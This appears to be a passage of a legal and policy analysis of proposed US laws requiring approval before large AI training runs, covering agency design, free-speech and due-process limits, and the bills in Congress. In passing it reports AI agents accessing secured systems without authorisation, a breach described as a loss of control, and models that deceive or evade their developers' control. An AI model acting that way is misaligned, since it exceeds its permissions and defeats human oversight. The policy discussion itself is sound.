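| Funding | Appropriations or fees | Both, with freedom to pay above federal salary scales |
| Sunset | None, or a fixed date | Expiry after seven years, with an outside review after three |
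| State law | Replace all state AI safety law, some, or none | Replace only state approval rules for the same runs |

If a laboratory designs a run and a cloud company operates the chips, each might assume that the other has filed for approval. The law should make the laboratory responsible for filing and forbid the cloud company from starting the job without a clearance number. This would give officials two chances to catch an unapproved run.

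A standard that required proof of safety would be unworkable, because nobody can prove that a model is safe before it exists. An "unreasonable risk" standard is looser, but the FDA and the EPA already apply versions of it, and judges have experience reviewing their decisions.

A maximum fine tied to computing cost grows with the run. The main training stage in the earlier example costs about $167 million, so the maximum would be about $500 million. The government should have to seek the fine in court, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a defendant accused of securities fraud had a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought civil penalties. Judges should also be able to bar a company from using weights it trained unlawfully, because otherwise a rich developer could treat the fine as part of the cost of the model.

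A sunset clause makes Congress revisit the law, but a short one risks lapses like those that have interrupted the Defense Production Act. If the law expired during a hold, the developer could restart the run immediately. Congress could avoid this by letting existing holds continue for, say, 90 days after expiry.

### Two defaults in statutory language

Under this provision, the run may proceed if the agency does nothing:

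> A developer may begin a covered training run 30 days after the Director receives a complete application, unless the Director issues a written hold within that period.

Under this one, it may not:

> No developer may begin a covered training run until the Director has approved a complete application in writing. The Director shall decide within 30 days. Failure to decide is not approval.

Suppose the developer files on 1 April and no reviewer opens the application. Under the "may proceed" wording, training can lawfully start on 1 May. Under the "may not proceed" wording, the developer would have to ask a court to order a decision. The court could order one but would not normally order the Director to approve the application.

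In both versions, the 30 days begin only when the application is "complete". An agency that wanted more time could keep finding something missing, and the 30 days would never begin. To prevent this, the statute could treat an application as complete after seven days unless the Director lists the gaps in writing.

An administration could also misuse either default by leaving the Director's office empty. Under a "may proceed" rule, an administration that disliked the law could disable the approval requirement this way. One that wanted leverage over developers could hold up every run if the rule were "may not proceed."

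### Which agency should decide

| Agency | Expertise | Access to classified information | Exposure to political direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Its testing centre knows the developers and their models, but is small | Its export-control staff handle classified cases; the testing centre would need more cleared staff | High; the president can dismiss the Secretary, who also promotes American exports |
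| Energy Department | Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and study weapons risks | The best of the four, because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories | High; it also works with AI companies on its own projects |
| New office in an existing department | It would have to recruit or borrow staff | Depends on the department | High, though the Senate could have to confirm its director |
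| Independent commission | It would have to recruit its own staff | Congress could provide it, as it did for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Once fairly low, now probably high |

Both departments have reasons to favour the industry. Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

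Until June 2026, an independent commission had the further advantage that Congress could bar the president from firing its members except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired two Federal Trade Commission members in March 2025 without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

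The majority relied on the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies, and sue in federal court. An AI commission with power to approve training runs would almost certainly have at least one of these powers. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the ruling gives the president broad authority to remove commissioners at agencies that exercise executive power. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have the same kind of statutory protection from removal that FTC commissioners had, so the NRC is no longer a safe model for an independent AI commission.

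The Federal Reserve is an exception, but an AI commission could hardly claim the same status. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either account, a commission created in 2027 would have no comparable history.

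If a court struck down a clause limiting the president's power to remove commissioners, the rest of the law would probably survive. In *Slaughter*, the majority noted that the Court had previously cut out such clauses and left the remainder intact. But the president would then control a strong licensing power that some members of Congress had voted for because they trusted an independent commission. Members should therefore grant only powers they would be willing to give a president they dislike.

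Congress still has other ways to limit political control. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. It warns that voting rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. For example, a five-member AI commission that needed four votes to order a hold could not order one if the president dismissed two members.

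A technical board might keep more independence if it had no decision-making power. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court noted that earlier cases had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could create a board that inspects runs and publishes findings, and leave decisions to a director whom the president can dismiss. The law could require the director to give written reasons for rejecting the board's advice. Judges might still let the president dismiss board members, but a rule protecting them from dismissal would be much more likely to survive in court than one protecting a licensing commissioner.

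A commission is slow, and that is harder to justify now that it offers little legal independence. The best arrangement is probably a Senate-confirmed director in the Commerce Department, with the Energy Department's laboratories doing the classified tests and a separate board publishing its findings.

### Whether approval would restrict speech

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust such orders more than punishment afterwards, because the public never gets to judge what the government suppressed. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's national security claims.

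Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify. They think a licensing scheme for models, with standards and deadlines, could survive if it has the right safeguards. The paper deals mostly with releasing models, though its definition of approval regulation includes training. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the analysis as a starting point and notes that the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise.

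#### The safeguards from film censorship

The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law did not protect exhibitors from long or mistaken delays. It required three things of such a system:

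1. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Later cases relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without requiring the city to go to court over each refusal. The rule still had to set adequate standards and allow judicial review.

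A training law could probably rely on the lighter test, but following *Freedman* would have few drawbacks. The "may proceed" default limits the first delay to 30 days. Requiring a judge to approve any hold longer than 60 days puts the burden on the government when the delay becomes serious.

#### Code as speech

The nearest cases about software concern encryption, which American law in the 1990s treated as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish the human-readable source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that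 more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* binds no other court.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

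Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for other people to read, whereas a developer that starts a training run publishes nothing. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. Weights are a long list of numbers that nobody reads to learn what their author thinks. Mark and Scher also cite later rulings that allowed regulation of software for what it does, including one that allowed a criminal charge over the export of nuclear reactor simulation software.

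#### Training as conduct, or as preparation for speech

The government would argue that training is conduct because chips consume electricity and change numbers, and no one receives a message until somebody uses the model. Mark and Scher compare model software to the plans for a skyscraper, which are partly functional and partly expressive. An official can check the foundations without censoring the architecture. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a law that regulates conduct for reasons unrelated to expression can survive if it serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

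Developers would reply that training prepares speech, so a government that can stop training can prevent the speech that would follow. Barthold argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that choices of training data, alignment objectives (the behaviour a developer trains for) and guardrails are editorial decisions. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression.

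A developer could also cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only about a dozen publishers paid. The Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press, and a small group within the press. A compute threshold also covers only a few large companies. The government would answer that large training runs pose a distinct danger, whereas large newspapers did not. That answer would be weaker if FLOP became a less reliable indicator of danger.

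Requiring approval for the training run itself looks more like regulating conduct than speech, but a condition that tells a developer which opinions to remove from its data, or which political questions its model should answer, looks more like regulating speech.

#### What courts have said about model outputs

Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers are not speech, because no one with First Amendment rights communicates when a model produces text. If he is right, training can hardly be preparation for speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, thinks restrictions on AI might raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or listeners.

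In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a suicide. She was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that early stage, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). A developer stopped before training would have more trouble with an argument based on users' rights, since the model has no users yet. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the First Amendment may still protect some, but not all, algorithmic output.

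The parties to such chatbot suits have since settled. AEI, a free-market think tank, still considers constitutional protection for chatbot speech perhaps the ultimate issue in this kind of litigation, and the issue is now before another federal court. In October 2026, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argued that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a shield, according to *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026).

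The Supreme Court can uphold a law without deciding whether it burdens speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Court assumed that the law burdened speech by forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, but unanimously upheld it because its purpose, protecting users' data from China, did not depend on what anyone said. Supporters of a training law could similarly argue that its purpose, containing AI systems, does not depend on what anyone says. The precedent would help them less against an American company, because the Court stressed the app's foreign control.

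#### Wording that lowers the risk

When xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, it called the law an attempt to embed the state's "preferred views" in AI systems, as Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) reports. A law requiring approval for training runs would be less open to that charge if it barred officials from considering the viewpoint or subject of any lawful expression the model might produce.

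Exemptions can also make a law vulnerable in court. In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana blocked the state from enforcing its ban on election deepfakes against the people who had sued. She partly cited the ban's exceptions for satire and parody, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). Exempting a training run because its model will write news or satire would also make the law depend on content, so any exemption should depend on size, security or the absence of internet access.

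Courts may also judge different functions of the same software separately. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose treated blocking content as protected speech but recommending it as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling. The law should therefore say that it regulates starting or continuing a computation, and that anyone may publish research, source code or criticism of the agency without approval.

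Rules that require testing whether a model gives weapons instructions are harder to draft, because the tester has to look at what the model writes. Mark and Scher expect a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. They think the government could succeed, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training, even for peaceful purposes. Putting the testing rules in a separate section would let the containment rules survive if a court rejected the testing rules.

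The filing duty raises another speech question because it forces the developer to provide information. In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law, AB 2013, that requires public summaries of training data. But he applied a more demanding test than courts have traditionally used for business disclosures, and said xAI might still win later. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) advises lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgments and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

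A training application needs some judgments, including a forecast of the model's abilities. Keeping the application confidential should help in court, since the California case concerned statements to the public. Drug companies also routinely give the FDA their scientific conclusions. The statute could still require facts about every run and let the developer explain the risks in its own words.

### Letting an agency change the threshold

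The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a developer could argue that only Congress may decide which runs need approval. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to leave such decisions to officials if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only in 1935.

The Supreme Court confirmed the test for delegating power to agencies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the payments. The challengers said Congress should have capped the amount. Six justices disagreed. They held that Congress had given the Commission both a general policy and boundaries by telling it to raise what was "sufficient" for services that the statute described.

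A clause that let the agency "adjust the threshold as appropriate" would invite a challenge. This version would be much safer:

> The Director may lower the notice threshold, but not below 10^25 operations, after publishing a finding that runs of that size can produce models capable of causing serious harm outside the developer's systems.

The provision specifies what the Director should look for and how far the threshold may fall. It should easily pass the present test, though the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* would apply a stricter one. A developer might object more strongly if crossing the new threshold were a crime. But in *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, even though people who sold them could go to prison. That law required a finding of imminent danger and limited how long the ban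 could last.

In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also allowed the Commission to have a private company estimate the fund's needs, because the Commission made the final decision. If the law lets an outside safety panel clear later runs in an approved programme, the Director should likewise supervise the panel and be free to overrule it.

### Secret evidence and fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk to approval regulation negligible, but advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. The "may proceed" default gives a developer a stronger due process claim, because the developer can start training after 30 days unless officials find a specified defect. Written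 reasons and a prompt appeal should satisfy due process.

Classified evidence makes this harder. If the government learned from a spy that China plans to steal a developer's weights, it could not safely explain how it knows. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned a president's order that a Chinese-owned company sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but did not require the government to hand over classified evidence.

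A training law could follow *Ralls* by requiring an unclassified summary with every hold. This would rule out an order like the June directive, which gave no specific reasons. Judges could read the classified material privately, and lawyers with security clearances could challenge it for the developer. A classified benchmark would be a poor trigger for the duty to file, because it would be unreasonable to penalize a company for crossing a threshold it is not allowed to know.

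Requiring reasons for a hold would also make retaliation easier to detect. The California court that ruled against the Pentagon's supply-chain label also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* reports that the court left open whether a company's choices about how others use its technology are protected speech. A developer that received a hold soon after criticising the president could rely on the ruling without having to settle that question.

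#### The weak claim for compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer might argue that a hold takes its chips by leaving them idle, but it would probably lose. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that requiring a permit is not in itself a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near a lake as an automatic taking. A developer on hold can also use its chips for other work.

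A leak of trade secrets would cost the government more. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. If the agency leaked a developer's training method to a competitor, the developer could have a large claim. A successful claim would normally bring money but leave the approval requirement in force.

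### Training abroad and foreign customers

Courts presume that American statutes apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If the law referred only to "any training run", a company might avoid it by using a data centre in Norway. Congress can prevent this by covering runs that an American company or its controlled affiliates direct, "wherever the computers are located". Congress has long had the power to regulate Americans' conduct abroad. A host country might forbid the company from sending some records to Washington, so inspections would sometimes need the host government's cooperation.

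Foreign firms that rent American computers are easier to regulate, because the computation happens in the United States. The most practical law would put the duty on the cloud provider. If a French laboratory wanted to rent 100,000 chips in Texas, the provider would ask how much computation the job needs and who controls it, then refuse to start without a clearance number. The provider would also have to add up orders from related customers, so that a company could not avoid the requirement by splitting a run among ten subsidiaries.

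Congress could apply the same duty to American cloud companies' data centres overseas. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, so there is precedent for regulating them. The American provider could still sue, but a foreign laboratory using those data centres would have few constitutional arguments of its own, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

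The law would not cover a foreign developer that trains in its own country, on its own chips or those of a foreign cloud company. Export controls could limit the developer's supply of American chips, but it would not have to show the US government its training plan. The law also could not recall weights that a foreign company has already published.

Congress could refuse to let Americans use models that foreign companies trained without an equivalent review. That would regulate a model's release rather than its training, and would raise a harder free-speech problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. American users could similarly claim a right to receive what a foreign model produces.

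### Which features would survive

Courts would be most likely to strike down removal protection for the officials who decide applications, since *Slaughter* almost directly forbids it. They would probably also strike down a standard based on the opinions expressed in a model's output, or an order forbidding a developer to discuss its own hold. An indefinite hold with no written reasons and no prompt appeal would be vulnerable to First Amendment and due process challenges. Letting the agency impose fines through its own judges would be risky after *Jarkesy*.

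The duty to file facts about a planned run is the part safest from a court challenge, especially if the filing stays confidential. A 30-day wait, short holds for broken containment or poor security, and a power to change the threshold within fixed limits should also stand. Clear language covering American companies' foreign runs and American cloud services would probably stand too.

The "may not proceed" default falls between these groups. If judges treat training as conduct, Congress can probably require written permission, as it does for nuclear reactors. If they treat it as preparation for speech, a rule that lets an agency block a run indefinitely by not responding looks much like the system in *Freedman*. If Congress still wanted this default, it could add a fallback clause under which the "may proceed" provision would take effect the same day a court struck down the requirement for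 written permission. Developers would still have to file and wait 30 days.

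## The bills in Congress, their supporters and the industry's opposition

No federal bill pending in early December 2026 appears to require a developer to get approval for each large training run. The FRONTIER Act, which has the most visible bipartisan support, relies on audits and emergency orders. A progressive bill would go further than requiring approval by pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The table compares both bills with other proposals since 2024.

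| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Does it act before training? | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model act (2024) | 10^26 FLOP for the strictest duties | Get a federal permit | Yes | Civil and criminal penalties | Apparently never introduced |
| S. 5616, from Senator Romney's group (2024) | Frontier models, and large data centres | Build in safeguards; submit to federal review before deployment | Partly | Refusal of deployment | Lapsed in January 2025 |
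| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Submit to Energy Department testing before deployment | No | At least $1 million a day | Pending in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; hire licensed auditors every six months | No | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Its authors split it into separate bills |
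| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for the biggest spenders | Publish reports on models; report incidents; audits for bigger developers | No, though Commerce could suspend a run in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | In House committee; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, Lieu (July 2026) | Training cost above $100 million | Keep the ability to shut the system down; obey Homeland Security shutdown orders | No | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Pending in the House |
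| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar (September 2026) | "Superintelligence", defined by capability, and other advanced AI | Do not build the first; pause the second until federal rules exist | Yes | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in both chambers |

Every pending bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

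### From a permit to train to an emergency stop

Only the model act clearly meets all five conditions for a training approval requirement. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote it in 2024 to show Congress what a full licensing law could look like. The closest proposal from senators came that April, when Mitt Romney, a Republican, and three colleagues proposed that developers notify officials before a frontier training run and get a licence before release. Their later bill, S. 5616, was introduced in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended. Its findings emphasize the risk that "bad actors" could misuse AI to develop biological and chemical weapons. The 2026 bills also address models that act without instructions or evade their developers' control.

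The FRONTIER Act would let a developer start training without approval, but the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency power to stop the run. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The main training stage in the earlier example takes 35 days, so even a provisional order could delay that run for longer than the stage was planned to take.

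This power resembles the FDA's clinical hold, except that the developer files no application first. Without a training plan to review, officials would have to learn of the danger another way, most likely from an incident report or a licensed auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. But only "very large" developers would have to keep such an auditor, so a well-funded newcomer could train a model without one.

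The threshold for an order is also high, since the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The July breach of Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, which the bill requires developers to report, but Commerce might have struggled to show that the breach threatened damage on that scale. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill but asked for government tools that work "upstream", before a catastrophe is imminent.

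The bill's test of good safety practice would be awkward to apply before training. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can at least try to compare the two for a finished model, but for a planned one the developer would have to estimate both, and it has a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

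Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bill could join related measures in a package for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Neither appears to have taken place by 4 December. The related measures, on subjects such as research funding and teacher training, passed the House Science Committee in July and then stalled.

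Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, the bill's other author, who had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her rewrite would make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would also leave stronger state laws in force. With new Democratic majorities, she may not need Obernolte to pass the bill in the House, but his support would help with a Republican president.

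### Pausing development altogether

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines this partly as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

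The bill would halt work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies that broke the law could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

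During the pause this would be a prohibition, since a developer could not apply for permission. Afterwards, if the department could only read a developer's plan, the law would require notice for training and approval for release. If the department could reject the plan, the law would come very close to the definition used here, though a forecaster would still have to check whether a FLOP threshold triggered the requirement.

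The bill also has a capability test, which is its weakest part. The test bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design weapons of mass destruction. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has such traits by the sponsors' own account. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists another criterion, accessing secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents did in July.

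Sanders and Casar can reply that the danger already exists and the law should cover it. That answers the complaint about scope, but developers still cannot know before training whether a model will be able to deceive people. A rule that carries prison sentences needs a trigger that developers can calculate in advance, such as a FLOP threshold.

Representative Ro Khanna also plans to introduce a bill that would ban self-improving AI until guardrails exist and place auditors in every frontier laboratory to report to a new federal agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The ban would apply to a type of research regardless of its size, so it could prohibit a small experiment while allowing an enormous training run that doesn't involve self-improving AI. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed a similar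 ban and an independent safety agency.

Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill dated 25 March 2026. Gizmodo reported that it would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on several subjects, including government approval of AI systems before release. A moratorium would slow the growth of training runs but would not require anyone to review them. Developers could keep using their existing data centres, so a company with spare capacity would gain an advantage over one that still had to build.

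Two proposals share the name "SAFE AI Act", so news that the Act has advanced could refer to either one. Senator Mark Warner's version would create a testing process led by the standards agency NIST. The House draft from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy goes further, because it might let regulators limit the inputs to training.

### What supporters want the government to control

Most advocates of new federal powers want them for finished or dangerous models. In his June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a federal power to block dangerous deployments. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* focuses on the bill's limits on state law and its failure to give whistleblowers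 a way to report violations. None of these positions requires officials to see a training plan.

Some of the warmest praise for audits comes from groups that promote them. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a collection of supporters' statements published by Capitol Releases. Fathom has also championed the bill's system of licensed private verifiers. These groups may be right about audits, but their approval is weak evidence that audits are enough.

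People who want to control the development of AI models tend to think that testing a finished model will be too late. Sanders told the Associated Press that "it doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" Several employees of AI companies endorsed his bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain of the result but said developers should not gamble on it.

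Not all campaigners who share those fears support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged President Trump and China's President Xi to agree on an enforceable deal. Supporters of a training approval requirement could offer notice-and-wait as a compromise, because it is more measured than a pause and still applies before training. No prominent sponsor has proposed this so far.

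### What the laboratories' leaders have asked for

Sam Altman's position has changed more than once. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. Such licensing could have covered training as well as release. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

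Altman moved partway back toward his earlier position in 2026. In June he complained about officials choosing OpenAI's customers, and in August his head of global affairs called for national standards with defined criteria and deadlines. By late September the Associated Press listed Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk among the industry leaders whose calls for more government oversight had put them at odds with Trump. Mandatory safety rules could involve audits, reporting or release approval, and Altman does not seem to have renewed his request for a licensing agency.

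Amodei made the strongest public call for a slowdown. In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026), he warned that within a year an incident like the July breach could lead to AI "taking over the entire internet". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate. Musk and Altman joined his call the same day.

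None of Amodei's three steps would require a federal permit to train, and a slowdown that companies coordinate among themselves is different from one that the government can enforce. Khanna said the essay did not go "nearly far enough" and called for liability or criminal penalties. These executives have conceded the danger but have not endorsed requiring approval for training, so a legislator who quotes them in support of it could misrepresent their position.

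### Who opposes prior approval

President Trump is the most important opponent. On 29 September, he said that AI executives would be "policing each other" and would not let anything go wrong because their companies were at stake. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. Johnson had argued earlier that Congress was less qualified than the developers to understand the technology.

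The administration's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 had already rejected a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). Read literally, that objection might not cover an approval requirement run by the Commerce Department, but it would cover the Sanders-Casar department. The White House has also opposed much weaker rules. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

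Trade associations object more to having many sets of duties than to the duties themselves. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft Great American AI Act, which would have required audits every six months, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in March that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". A FLOP threshold is open to that criticism because it tracks risk only loosely.

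Investors and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have opposed controls that apply before release. In 2024 Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought California's SB 1047, partly because they feared developers would be less willing to publish a model's weights if they were responsible for what others did with it. In October 2025 David Sacks, as White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would protect its position. Yet in June 2026 he publicly defended the government's reasons for acting against Anthropic's models. Evidently, someone can oppose a standing approval requirement and still support government intervention in a particular case.

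Not all civil-liberties groups side with industry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has spent much of the past year defending state AI laws against the administration. It complained that Colorado's rewritten AI Act dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Most constitutional objections to licensing come from writers who regard AI output as protected speech.

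### Money, elections and polls

Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 to prepare for the 2026 midterms, with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart set up Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call.

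The laboratories initially spent much less on direct lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 figure, while Meta reported about $24 million across all issues. It is hard to tell from these totals how much was spent on training approval, because disclosure forms do not divide spending by position.

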